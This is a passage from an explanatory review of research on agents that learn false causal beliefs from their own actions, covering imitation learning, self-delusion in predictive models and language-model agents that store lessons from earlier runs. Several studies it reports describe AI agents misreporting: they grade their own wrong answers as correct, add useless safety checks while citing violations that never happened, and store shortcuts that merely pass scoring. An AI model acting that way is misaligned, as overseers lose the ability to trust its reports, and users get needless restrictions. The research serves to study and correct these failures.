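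Ding and colleagues' own method scored 0.99. It takes a recorded situation, replaces the value of one feature with a very different value from an otherwise similar situation, and uses a learned causal model to predict what would happen next. The agent then trains on a mixture of real and altered experience. Swapping values sometimes breaks genuine causal links too, and they tested the method only on situations that a short list of numbers can describe.

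### Paying an agent to disprove its model

If the problem is that nobody sets the features, the agent could try to set them itself. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, reward an agent for doing so. Their example is someone who predicts sunrise from a rooster's crow. That person could discover the mistake by moving out of earshot, because the sun would still rise when they couldn't hear the crow.

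The data can favour the rooster even if the learner sometimes leaves. Suppose the learner could instead measure the sun's position, but gets this wrong on 5 per cent of days, and that it is out of earshot on one day in a thousand. Over a thousand days, predictions based on the rooster fail once and predictions based on the sun's position fail fifty times. Volodin and colleagues therefore define the right causal model $G^*$ by its performance under the policy that is worst for it,

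$$G^* = \arg\min_G \max_\pi L_\pi(G),$$

where $L_\pi(G)$ is the prediction error of model $G$ on the data that policy $\pi$ produces. A policy of living far from any rooster makes the rooster model fail every day, while the other model still fails on only 5 per cent of days.

In one grid-world experiment, an agent eats food to stay healthy and collects keys to open chests. It usually picks up a key before it reaches the food, and it sometimes sees food in cells that contain none. As a result, in a model fitted to the agent's experience, having keys wrongly appears to improve health. To discover the mistake, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat.

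Volodin and colleagues first fit a causal model to data from a random policy. They then train the agent on a new reward that pays it for producing data that contradict the model, refit the model to all the data, and repeat. They compared three such rewards:

- The *loss* reward pays the agent for the model's total prediction error.
- The *edge* reward picks one supposed causal link and pays the agent for making the cause high while the effect is low.
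- The *node* reward pays the agent for setting one feature to a chosen value while changing little else.

In the two environments where keys and food tended to go together, agents that acted at random or pursued the ordinary reward very rarely produced data that led to the right model. The special rewards succeeded more often over ten runs, and the loss reward worked best. The edge and node rewards, which depend on picking the right link or feature to test, stopped finding good policies as the environment became more complex. When the game placed its objects at random, a random policy was enough, because keys and food no longer went together.

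Volodin and colleagues also prove that a random policy is enough if one of the models the learner considers fits the data perfectly under every policy. But the proof assumes unlimited data. If exposing a false link takes a particular sequence of 20 choices between two actions, an agent choosing at random will produce that sequence less than once in a million attempts on average.

The loss reward would also help at the kiosk. If the learner predicts an arrival rate of 0.2 for every evening, its average squared error is 0.16 when the kiosk is closed and 0.52 when it is open. A learner that had tried both and was rewarded for its errors would keep opening the kiosk. But it couldn't represent what it found unless its model included whether the kiosk was open. Rewarding errors also encourages the learner to watch anything unpredictable, such as coin tosses, even when there is nothing to learn.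 In the grid world, the researchers had chosen the causal model's features by hand.

*ReCCoVER* (2022) checks whether a trained agent relies on spurious correlations. It sets features to new values, which breaks their usual correlations, and compares policies that rely on different subsets of features. If a policy that ignores a feature does better in the altered environment, the agent was probably relying on a spurious link.

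### Larger systems

The grid-world experiments are now mainly of historical interest as a guide to how agents perform. The networks were tiny, and Suau and colleagues designed the mazes to expose the problem. *Breaking Habits* reuses the three environments, and Suau explicitly draws no conclusion about more complex ones. The clearest signs in larger systems that an agent's own policy creates the misleading link come from older work. Besides the Sonic agents, Suau and colleagues cite simulated robots that performed poorly when started from postures their policies would not produce.

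More recent experiments show that larger agents pick up irrelevant features, but these features come from the data or the experimenters. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) discusses robots that receive camera images and instructions in words. If the training data tie each task to particular scenes, a robot can ignore the instruction and infer the task from the scene. More data helps only if it varies the link between scene and task.

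Planning with a learned model can worsen an agent's reliance on a spurious feature. In a simple simulation in *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025), agents learned to rely on a feature that had no effect on their reward. An agent that also learned a model of its environment used the false link both to choose actions and to generate imaginary experience for its own training. It failed catastrophically when conditions differed greatly from those in training.

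*Spurious Tool Use* trained language-model agents on 500 factual questions, which web search helps to answer, and 500 mathematics problems. Only the factual questions included a cue, such as a made-up web index number. When simple mathematics problems later included the cue, the agent searched the web on 40.1 per cent of them, compared with 0.9 per cent without it. Its accuracy was 83.0 per cent with the cue and 84.4 per cent without it, so a reward for correct answers did little to discourage the needless searches.

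The researchers added programming cues to the mathematics problems, but these cues did not make agents run code on factual questions to a comparable extent. During training, the agents had improved at the factual questions but hardly at the mathematics. *Spurious Tool Use* concludes that an agent has to learn to use a tool well before it connects the tool with an irrelevant cue. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since programming cues on the factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. The researchers then had another language model judge every tool call and deducted 0.5 from the reward for each one it judged unnecessary. With this penalty in training, the web index cue no longer increased searching on the mathematics problems.

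## Models that take their own choices as evidence

The agents in the mazes learned from their own actions, but many systems start by learning from someone else's. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and a driving program may learn from recordings of human drivers. These people's choices reveal what they knew. When an experienced driver slows down for no visible reason, a passenger can guess that there is a hazard ahead. A model trained on these records learns to make the same inference, and it may keep making it from its own choices, an error called *self-delusion*.

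### The prize and the frog

In the box problem that introduced the *do* operator, one box holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which opens the right one. Suppose a log of a thousand rounds records which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not the location $\theta$ that the expert knew. About 500 entries are "box 1, prize" and the rest are "box 2, prize". A model that predicts this log as well as possible gives a probability of 1/2 to the expert opening each box and, given the expert's choice, a probability of 1 to the prize.

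Now someone uses the model to play. It has to choose before it sees anything, so it picks a box at random, following its own predictions. It then predicts the contents from its choice. Because every opened box in the log held a prize, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks, but half the time the box holds the frog. Ortega and colleagues work through all four combinations of who chooses and what the model can see.

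| Who opens the box | Can the model see the location? | Predicted chance of a prize | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Expert | no | 1 | 1 |
| Model | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Model | no | 1 | 1/2 |

What the model should conclude about $\theta$ after an action $a$ and an outcome $o$ depends on who chose the action. The formula on the left is right for the expert's actions, and the one on the right for the model's own:

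$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta) \qquad\qquad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the model must still rescale the results to sum to one over the possible locations. The formulas differ only in the term $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would choose $a$ if the truth were $\theta$. Someone who doesn't know $\theta$ is equally likely to choose $a$ whatever $\theta$ is, so the term drops out in the rescaling. Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. The right-hand formula correctly puts the prize in box 2. The left-hand formula gives no answer because both boxes get a weight of zero: the frog rules out box 1, and the choice of box 1 rules out box 2.

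If the expert sometimes errs, the left-hand formula does give an answer, but it can be a very bad one. Ortega and colleagues simulate a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model that treats its own pull as the expert's multiplies the odds that the arm it pulled is the best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. It then multiplies those odds by 3 if the arm pays out, or divides them by 3 if it doesn't.

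| How the model treats its own pull | Odds on that arm after a payout | Odds on that arm after no payout |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence | × 18 | × 2 |
| As an intervention | × 3 | ÷ 3 |

When the model treats its own pulls as evidence, even a pull that fails doubles the odds in favour of the arm. In one simulated run, the model pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, and it paid out five times. Treating those pulls as evidence gives odds of about 31 billion to 1 in favour of this arm over the best one, while treating them as interventions gives odds of almost 20,000 to 1 against it. Two of the three runs that treated pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm, while all three that treated them as interventions came to favour the best one. Three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the table shows why it is so hard for the model to recover after favouring a wrong arm.

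Unlike the false belief at the kiosk, which agreed with everything the learner saw, this one conflicts with the results. The model predicts that its favourite arm will pay out 75 per cent of the time, but the arm pays out only 25 per cent of the time, so comparing its predictions with its results would reveal the problem. The model still becomes more confident in its belief, because it treats each new pull as evidence for the arm, and that evidence outweighs the poor result.

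### Knowing which term to drop

Dropping the right term requires knowing that the prize's location influenced the choice and not the other way round, and the log doesn't contain this information. The log would be the same if an assistant always put the prize in the box a player had just picked, and in that case a model that predicted with certainty that its chosen box held the prize would be right.

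A model trained only on boxes and contents also has no record of $\theta$, although the correct formula uses it. Ortega and colleagues show how to solve this problem while the expert is still available. During training, the model predicts the expert's next action, then acts on a random draw from that prediction. The expert, who can see $\theta$, reveals what they would have done, and training adjusts the model's prediction towards that action. The model is never trained to predict its own action, so it learns not to treat that action as evidence about $\theta$.

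Recordings alone are not enough for this method, because once the model's choice differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with the model's choice may come from a round with a different $\theta$. Ortega and colleagues call learning from recordings alone an open problem.

The difficulty disappears when the model can observe the hidden fact $\theta$, as in the third row of the first table. The choice of box then adds no information about $\theta$, so conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. Observations that reveal $\theta$ indirectly work too. In a conversation, $\theta$ might be what the writer of a text knew or intended. If the prompt makes this clear, a language model will infer little more about it from its own words, but it may infer a good deal from them if the prompt is ambiguous and it can't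 find out more.

### Braking because the brake light is on

Copying recorded behaviour can also lead a model to choose the wrong action. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), two networks learn to drive by copying a human driver. Both see the same view of the road, but only one sees the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. That network learns to brake when the light is on, and drives badly.

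Suppose the driver brakes once every 400 video frames, for 20 frames, and the light lags the pedal by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" matches the driver in 398 of the 400 frames, missing only the frame where the braking starts and the one just after it ends. When the rule drives the car, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two control tasks and three video games by showing the imitator its previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, this made the imitator better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings it was not trained on, but worse at playing. In an earlier experiment they cite, which used a realistic driving simulator, a network given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it, but covered about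 half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this reliance on the previous action the copycat problem.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the brake light and self-delusion as cases of one problem, with the road hazard as a confounder that causes both the expert's braking and the light. In both cases, a connection that held while the expert was in charge no longer holds when the model takes over. But more recordings can help with the brake light. A pedestrian in the road is visible to the network, and a rule based on the pedestrian would match the driver in all 400 frames. With many more demonstrations, some of de Haan and colleagues' imitators caught up, though others never did. A longer log of the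 expert's choices would not help in the box problem, because no entry in it would count against being certain of the prize.

De Haan and colleagues correct this by letting the imitator act. They train one network that can act using any subset of the features it sees, try out different subsets, and keep the features associated with higher rewards. In the two control tasks, this identified the true causes after tens of trial runs. For Pong, they first reduced the screen to 30 features. Because 30 features still allow about a billion subsets, the method estimates the value of each feature separately. They also tried asking the expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions, which worked in the control tasks but not in the video games.

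### Retraining on one's own actions

If the delusion comes from training on records of somebody else's choices, a model could collect records of its own choices instead. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that retraining on these records removes the delusion, even without an expert's help.

Let the model open a thousand boxes and record what it finds. About 500 contain the prize, so a model that retrains on these records predicts the prize with probability 1/2. It still conditions on its own action exactly as before. The answer is now right because nobody who knew the location chose the boxes. In general, the two sets of records teach the model

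$$\underbrace{\sum_\theta P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid \theta)}{P(a)}}_{\text{from the expert's actions}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_\theta P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)}_{\text{from its own actions}},$$

where $\pi$ is the expert's policy. The fraction compares how often the expert takes action $a$ when the truth is $\theta$ with how often the expert takes it overall. Retraining removes this fraction from the data, just as treating the action as an intervention removes $P(a \mid \theta)$ from the calculation.

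Douglas and colleagues define the size of the delusion as $KL\big(p(a \mid \theta)\,\|\,p(a)\big)$, which measures how much the expert's choice depends on the hidden fact $\theta$. It is zero if the expert ignores $\theta$. In the box problem it is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, because knowing $\theta$ raises the probability of the expert's choice from 1/2 to 1.

The proof holds only if the model sees real outcomes and the hidden fact is drawn afresh each time, independently of the model's action. If the model recorded its predictions instead of looking inside the boxes, it would add a thousand more prizes to the log. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model retrained on a web full of its own text would confirm its delusions in this way. Mixing the expert's records with the model's only partly corrects the error. With a thousand rounds from each, three in four opened boxes contain a prize,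 which is too low a rate if the expert chooses next and too high if the model does.

Douglas and colleagues tested the argument on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five have a new random setting each time. The experts in the training data know the full code. After learning from them, a small network predicted that the lock would open as soon as it had flipped the last switches, although it had no access to the full code. The researchers measured the divergence between its predictions and the correct probabilities. Retraining the network on its own games, with the failures marked as failures, cut the divergence from 1.39 to 0.18. A model that was certain of an event with a one-in-four chance would score 1.39. But retraining only raised the share of games in which the network found the right code from 16.3 to 17.1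 per cent. A network that learned from random play without any expert games found the code in 0.05 per cent of games, so the expert games were very useful despite the delusion.

### Expecting to play badly later

A model's actions can also mislead it about who is acting. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. The model chooses its next action as if a less competent player would choose the later ones. They illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses.

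Suppose a model learns from people who play at random, and then copies those who won. A random player who starts with a diamond wins one time in four, and one who starts with a heart wins one time in two. Only a third of the winners therefore started with a diamond, so the model starts with one a third of the time. Every winner who started with a diamond went on to play two more, so the model does the same and wins whenever it starts with a diamond. It usually avoids this start because most of the random players who tried it lost.

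If the model now retrains on the games it won itself, the odds in favour of starting with a diamond double, because that start wins twice as often as the other. They go from 1 to 2 to even, then to 2 to 1, 4 to 1 and so on. Douglas and colleagues define the incoherence of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\kappa(\pi) = \sum_s KL\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, \text{win})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

which measures how far the policy's choices in games it wins differ from its choices in general. They prove that repeated retraining brings this to zero and leads to an optimal policy, as long as the first policy gives every action some chance in every situation.

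They tested this on noughts and crosses with a *Decision Transformer*, a network that predicts the next move given the result it should aim for. They trained it on all 255,168 possible games, then had it aim for wins against an opponent that moved at random. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised its average score when it moved first from 0.71 to 0.83, with a draw counting as half a win. Their measure of incoherence fell from 4.5 to 4.0, then rose to 4.6. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the long run. But the experiment supports the explanation much less well than it supports the claim that retraining improves play, since a network might also improve by practising against the opponent it will face.

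### How the same training creates new errors

Retraining a model on its own actions first corrects an error it inherited from someone else's data, but can later produce a new one. As the model improves, its behaviour narrows. In the card game, ten more rounds of retraining after the first would leave only about one game in 1,000 that starts with a heart. A narrow policy can cause policy confounding, as in the maze experiments, where training on their own actions taught agents to rely on misleading features.

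The kiosk can go through both stages. Suppose its previous owner had a concert calendar and opened in the evening only on concert nights, which are one night in five. When the kiosk is open, a customer comes with probability 0.9 on concert nights and 0.6 on other nights. When it is closed, the probability is 0.2 on any night. The new owner is a learner that has no calendar and trains on one set of records at a time.

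| Evening records the learner trains on | Arrival rate when open | Arrival rate when closed | Effect on the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous owner's | 0.90 | 0.20 | overrates opening |
| Its own, opening on a coin toss | 0.66 | 0.20 | judges both correctly |
| Its own, always opening | 0.66 | no data | can't tell whether opening matters |

The previous owner's records mislead the learner because the owner opened more often on concert evenings. When the learner tosses a coin to decide whether to open, it removes that link, and its estimate falls to $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.66$. Since this is above one half, the learner then opens every evening, and its new records contain no closed evenings. If it comes to think that evenings are busy whether or not it opens, it will expect two customers every three evenings even with the shutters down.

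Douglas and colleagues' proofs don't rule this out because of their assumptions. The proof about delusion assumes the model can use everything it has observed so far, but the maze agent stopped using the coloured signal it had seen at the start. Retraining removes the influence of the expert's hidden knowledge on the choice of action, but it doesn't remove a link between two features, such as signal and location, that the agent's own earlier actions have created.

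### Tests on language models

Language models are usually trained first on text written by people and then on their own output. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses that it was Maxwell. In text written by people, such a statement usually comes from someone who knew the answer, so the model may then treat its own guess as a fact.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether seeing its own earlier answer makes a model less likely to change it. They asked a model which of two latitudes was right for a city, then let it answer again, sometimes with advice from a fictitious second model. The model changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the prompt hid its first answer, and 13.1 per cent when the prompt showed it.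 When it saw its first answer and received no advice, it never changed its answer. The first answer came from knowledge the model still had, so seeing that answer again should not have made the model more confident.

Self-delusion is only one possible explanation for the gap. The gap disappeared when the prompt credited the first answer to another model. If the model had been treating the answer as coming from someone who knew the correct one, changing the attribution should have made little difference. This result fits better with a tendency to stay consistent, which the model could have learned from text in which people stand by what they have said.

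A model may also treat its earlier output as evidence of how competent the writer is. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*) had models keep a running total over many turns and planted mistakes in the record of their earlier answers. The researchers scored only whether each new addition was correct, and the models made more new mistakes when the record contained more mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 100 turns with a correct record, but they also got worse when the record contained errors.

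Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training on their own actions could explain this, but Sinha and colleagues point out that these models also no longer see their earlier reasoning, and that they did not refer back to their earlier answers in the reasoning the researchers inspected. Removing the history helped other models too, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

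*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes a close counterpart to the gambling machine. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 2 models a history of button presses and rewards in which one button appeared repeatedly. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, regardless of its reward. The repetition would have been evidence that the button was a good choice if an expert had pressed the buttons, but the presses came from a random program. The model with 27 billion parameters chose the most frequent button only 14 per cent of the time, though it tended to stick with the best button it had already tried.

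Schmied and colleagues then trained the smallest model by reinforcement learning on its own choices, with real rewards. For histories with at most ten repetitions, it then chose the most frequent button 35 per cent of the time, down from 70. Among these experiments, this is the most direct support for the idea that real feedback on a language model's own actions makes it less likely to treat them as evidence, though the model was small and the bias remained strong with many repetitions.

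Feedback corrects only the parts of a model's output that it evaluates. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models on factual questions and rewarded them only for the final answer. Between 25 and 55 per cent of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement. When the final answer was right, the training reinforced the whole text, including any false statements in it. The models became, on average, 4.8 percentage points more likely to pick those statements as correct in multiple-choice tests. The increase was only 0.2 points for false statements that the models produced on questions outside the training.

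This resembles the model that writes "prize" in its log without opening the box, since no outcome counts against the false statements. The effect was strongest for the hardest questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this is because the training method gives a correct answer more weight when few of the model's attempts succeed. The models also became about 7 percentage points less likely to choose "none of the above". They memorised false statements they had retracted later in their reasoning about as strongly as the ones they had let stand.

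## Language-model agents that write lessons from their own runs

A language-model agent can learn without any change to its weights. After each task, the model writes down what it has learned, and the system adds some of these notes to the prompt for later tasks. Anyone can read these beliefs, but the agent still forms them from runs that its earlier beliefs influenced.

### From a run to a lesson and back

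Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a system of this kind for agents that browse websites and fix software. It repeats five steps:

1. The agent looks up lessons from the most similar earlier tasks and adds them to its instructions.
2. It attempts the task.
3. A language model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
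4. After a success, a model writes down the strategies that worked. After a failure, it writes down what went wrong and how to avoid it.
5. The system stores the new lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the lessons increased the success rate from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent with one of Google's Gemini models and from 46.7 to 53.9 per cent with another. So agents can learn something useful this way. But the judge may mistake a failure for a success, the writer may blame the wrong cause, and a later reader may apply good advice in the wrong situation. Also, an agent that blames a failure on the tool it used in a single run has not seen what would have happened with another tool.

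### A lesson from one unlucky run

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a lesson can make bad luck in one run affect an agent's next decision. In each of the study's 256 invented situations, an agent repeatedly does a task with one of two tools. In one example, a tool for exporting sales records had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the alternative in 145 of 240. If the better tool fails once more, its success rate falls only from 84.2 to 83.8 per cent, so it is still clearly the better choice.

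Nakayashiki scripted a previous run for each situation and assigned it a success or a failure. A language model then wrote a lesson from this run, using lightly adapted instructions from ReasoningBank. A fresh session of the same model saw the full log, the result of the previous run and one note, and named the tool it would use first in the next run. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers in all. The table shows how often they chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

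| Note in the prompt | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| A lesson written as if the run had succeeded | 0.4% |
| A lesson written from the failure | 11.6% |
| The same, with a reminder to judge the decision and not its outcome | 7.5% |
| The same, with one neutral instruction for successes and failures | 3.1% |

The lesson added no new observations, because the reader already had the log and knew about the failure. But the reader knew only that its notes came from earlier runs, so it could have mistaken the lesson for additional experience. The lesson affected the choice of tool only after a recent failure. When the prompt reported that the better tool had just succeeded, readers with the same lesson chose the worse tool 0.2 per cent of the time.

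Some of these choices may have been reasonable, because a tool that has just failed might still be broken. Half the logs included a note that failures were independent one-off events, which rules out that reason. The lesson's effect was 18.1 percentage points without the note and 4.2 points with it, and only the 4.2-point effect is clearly a mistake.

With the lesson from the failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1 per cent of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Qwen advised switching to the other backup tool if the first one failed during a run. The model reading the lesson applied this advice to its first choice in the next run, when nothing had failed yet. In another lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 called a failure "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the better tool.

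Nakayashiki also planted notes that contained only an order to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 obeyed in only 4 of 2,048 answers, but the lessons they wrote themselves led them to the worse tool 12.5 and 10.5 per cent of the time, respectively. A developer who tested these models only with planted orders would have missed the problem.

Lucky successes had almost no effect on which tool readers chose. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, readers chose it 0.4 per cent of the time when given the lesson and 0.3 per cent when given an irrelevant fact. One possible reason is that the log contains evidence against the worse tool. Another is that under ReasoningBank's instruction for failures, the model has to work out why the run failed, which presupposes that something was wrong with the run.

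The results for the two changed instructions fit the second explanation, since both instructions weaken that presupposition. The reminder clearly helped three of the six most affected models. The neutral instruction, which also invited the model to say if nothing needed to change, helped five. Neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Nakayashiki did not test whether these instructions would also make agents slow to notice a tool that had really broken.

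The study covers one part of the cycle, from an outcome through a lesson to the next choice. Agents read each lesson once and never ran the tool they chose. In a full cycle, an agent that switched to a tool with a 40% failure rate would soon have new failures to explain, so this mistake might correct itself, unlike the kiosk's belief about evenings.

### Faults that never occurred

A model primed to find a fault may report one that does not exist. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five language models records of a simple board game and a menu of checks they could add to the program around the player. One check blocked a "special-rule violation", which could not occur in these games, and every move in the records was labelled legal. The models turned this check on in none of 60 runs when the moves had no noticeable pattern, but in 15 of 60 when a few games happened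 to contain a repeated square. In those 15 runs they cited violations that had never happened. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15.

The invention occurred when the pattern resembled a rule from real board games, the instructions described the games as failures, and nothing stated that the list of rules was complete. Removing any one of these conditions stopped it.

Wang and colleagues also ran four rounds in which the models could only add checks. The useless check entered the program in 11 of 60 runs, even though these instructions did not assume that there had been failures. The edits accumulated, but the game records stayed the same, so the models were not learning from data they had influenced. New games would not have been evidence against the check either, because it never blocks anything, just as no dawn after the ritual is evidence against the tribe's belief. When a model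 had to cite a real failure that the check would have fixed, the check stayed out of the program in all 60 runs.

Language models may also see false connections in text that gives them no reason to expect a fault. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, none newer than GPT-5.2, 39 statements about two animal communities. Twenty-six statements described one community and 13 the other, but 9 in 13 were favourable for both. When choosing a teammate, most models favoured the community with 26 statements more strongly than people did. Mai and colleagues infer from this that the models wrongly associated that community with good behaviour.

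A model that merely preferred the better-documented community would make the same choice, so this is weak evidence of a false belief. The models also tended to see causal connections in ambiguous stories, which is closer to believing a false cause. The experiment involved no actions or memory, so it is relevant only to the step where a model turns a record into a lesson.

### The self-confirmation trap

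An agent can also draw the wrong lesson from a mistake it really made. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *self-confirmation trap* for when an agent makes an error and then stores a lesson that endorses or excuses it. In the paper's example, the rules forbid customers to pay for a reservation change with travel certificates. An agent tries to use one, and the system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it did the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again.

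Despite the name, this differs from a self-confirming belief, which agrees with everything the learner observes. The lesson about certificates conflicts with a written rule and a rejected payment, so a careful reader of the record could catch the error without a new experiment. Zhu and colleagues try to catch such errors from the records by dividing the work among three models. Two different models each attempt the task twice. A third compares the four records and proposes lessons, and the system stores a lesson only if both of the first two models approve it.

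They compared this method with others on simulated customer service tasks. The second column of the table comes from three people who read lessons from retail tasks without knowing which method had produced them. The third column is the average success rate on airline, retail and telecom tasks that were not used to produce the lessons.

| How the lessons were made | Lessons that endorse an error | Success on new tasks |
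|---|---|---|
| No lessons | – | 76.4% |
| The agent reflects on one run | 22% | 76.5% |
| ReasoningBank, one run | 16% | 77.9% |
| ReasoningBank, four runs compared | 11% | 81.1% |
| Separate acting, summarising and reviewing | 5% | 85.1% |

An agent that only reflected on its own runs gained almost nothing on new tasks. The reviewers rejected 88 per cent of the incorrect lessons, but also 18 per cent of the correct ones. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from using different models. On retail tasks the agents had seen before, the full method succeeded 88.6 per cent of the time, compared with 86.6 to 87.1 per cent for versions that used one model in every role. Zhu and colleagues also don't report how many lessons the three people read, so it is uncertain how precise the error rates are.

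Another of their experiments shows that a bad lesson can cause later errors. They chose new tasks for which the agent would look up a lesson known to be wrong, and ran them 60 times under each of three conditions. With the wrong lesson in place, the agent repeated the error in 50 per cent of runs and succeeded in 40 per cent. When they removed the lesson, it repeated the error in 30 per cent and succeeded in 55 per cent. When they corrected the lesson, it repeated the error in 20 per cent and succeeded in 65 per cent.

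The agents could consult earlier lessons while the store was growing, but the store was frozen during the tests, so the study does not show what happens when an agent keeps learning from its own work. The reviewers also judged each lesson only from the existing records, without rerunning the task. They could catch a lesson that conflicted with those records, but not a plausible false belief about an action that no model had taken.

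### Running the whole cycle

Three studies from 2026 let each run influence the lessons or examples that guided later runs. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the full cycle three times with ReasoningBank and with an older system that stores successful routines. Results varied more with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons, because an early accident can affect every later prompt.

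The order of the tasks also mattered. In the usual order, ReasoningBank raised the success rate on WebArena by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. In shuffled orders, its success rate was 4.5 points lower than the agent's without memory. The usual order starts with easy tasks, which gives the agent more early successes to learn from. Ye and colleagues gave the model that wrote the lessons the benchmarks' own scores, so the decline cannot be explained by agents that overrated their own work.

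They found that one mistaken habit spread through the stored lessons. When a map website failed to load, as it sometimes did, the agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe and ignores roads. Occasionally the estimate was close enough to pass, so the agent stored the method as a lesson. The earlier this happened, the more often the agent retrieved and used the lesson in later runs. An agent that goes straight to the formula also doesn't find out whether the website is working again.

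Here a lucky success misled the web agent, although lucky successes barely affected Nakayashiki's readers, who, unlike the agent, had a log of hundreds of runs for each tool. But misleading lessons like this one may explain only part of the overall decline. Ye and colleagues recovered 31 per cent of the performance lost in shuffled orders by telling the writing model which actions were possible, how the benchmark scored the task and which clicks had failed.

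In practice, an agent usually has no benchmark to score its work. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied what happens when an agent grades itself. Three models that graded their own answers to factual questions accepted between 31 and 54 per cent of the wrong ones as correct. The researchers then ran an agent through 1,534 database questions. For each one, it looked up the four most similar earlier attempts, wrote a query, graded the result and stored it.

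Let $p$ be the share of the agent's trusted attempts that are wrong. Suppose the agent makes errors at a rate $e$, accepts its wrong answers with probability $\ell$ and accepts its right ones with probability $s$. The share of wrong attempts among those it newly accepts is then

$$p' = \frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,s}, \qquad e = e_0 + \kappa p.$$

Here $e_0$ is the error rate when every trusted attempt is right, and $\kappa$ measures how much wrong examples increase it. The measured values were $e_0 = 0.32$, $\kappa = 0.38$, $\ell = 0.76$ and $s = 0.90$. If the stored attempts had no effect on the agent, 28 per cent of the accepted ones would be wrong. But storing that many wrong attempts raises the agent's error rate to 43 per cent, which raises the wrong share of accepted attempts to 39 per cent. Repeating the calculation raises that share to 43, then 44, and finally 45 per cent. The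 observed share was 42 per cent, much closer to the 45 per cent predicted with feedback than to the 28 per cent predicted without it.

The value of $\kappa$ comes from a correlation, which may arise because hard questions resemble other hard questions that the agent got wrong before. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the correlation held within every band of difficulty. The memory was still useful on balance, as the agent answered 54.0 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 52.4 per cent for an agent without memory.

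A stronger judge did not solve the problem, because it tended to make the same mistakes as the model it was judging. On the factual questions, when three other models all agreed, they were right only 21 per cent of the time. A judge that looked up evidence did far better. Asadolahi and colleagues used a simpler outside check for the database agent. They stopped the agent from trusting queries that crashed, returned nothing, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question, and its accuracy rose to 56.9 per cent.

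Removing a false lesson may not remove the belief. If the kiosk's owner tore up a note that evenings are quiet and wrote a new one from the camera's records, the owner would reach the same conclusion. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. A faulty rule shapes the agent's runs, and the agent later infers the same rule from those runs.

They propose storing records of past runs but no lessons. For each new task, the agent can use the relevant records to write temporary advice, which it discards afterwards. They tested several kinds of memory over ten rounds, with three models and three sets of simulated tasks. The table shows the success rates on new tasks, averaged over all nine combinations of model and task set.

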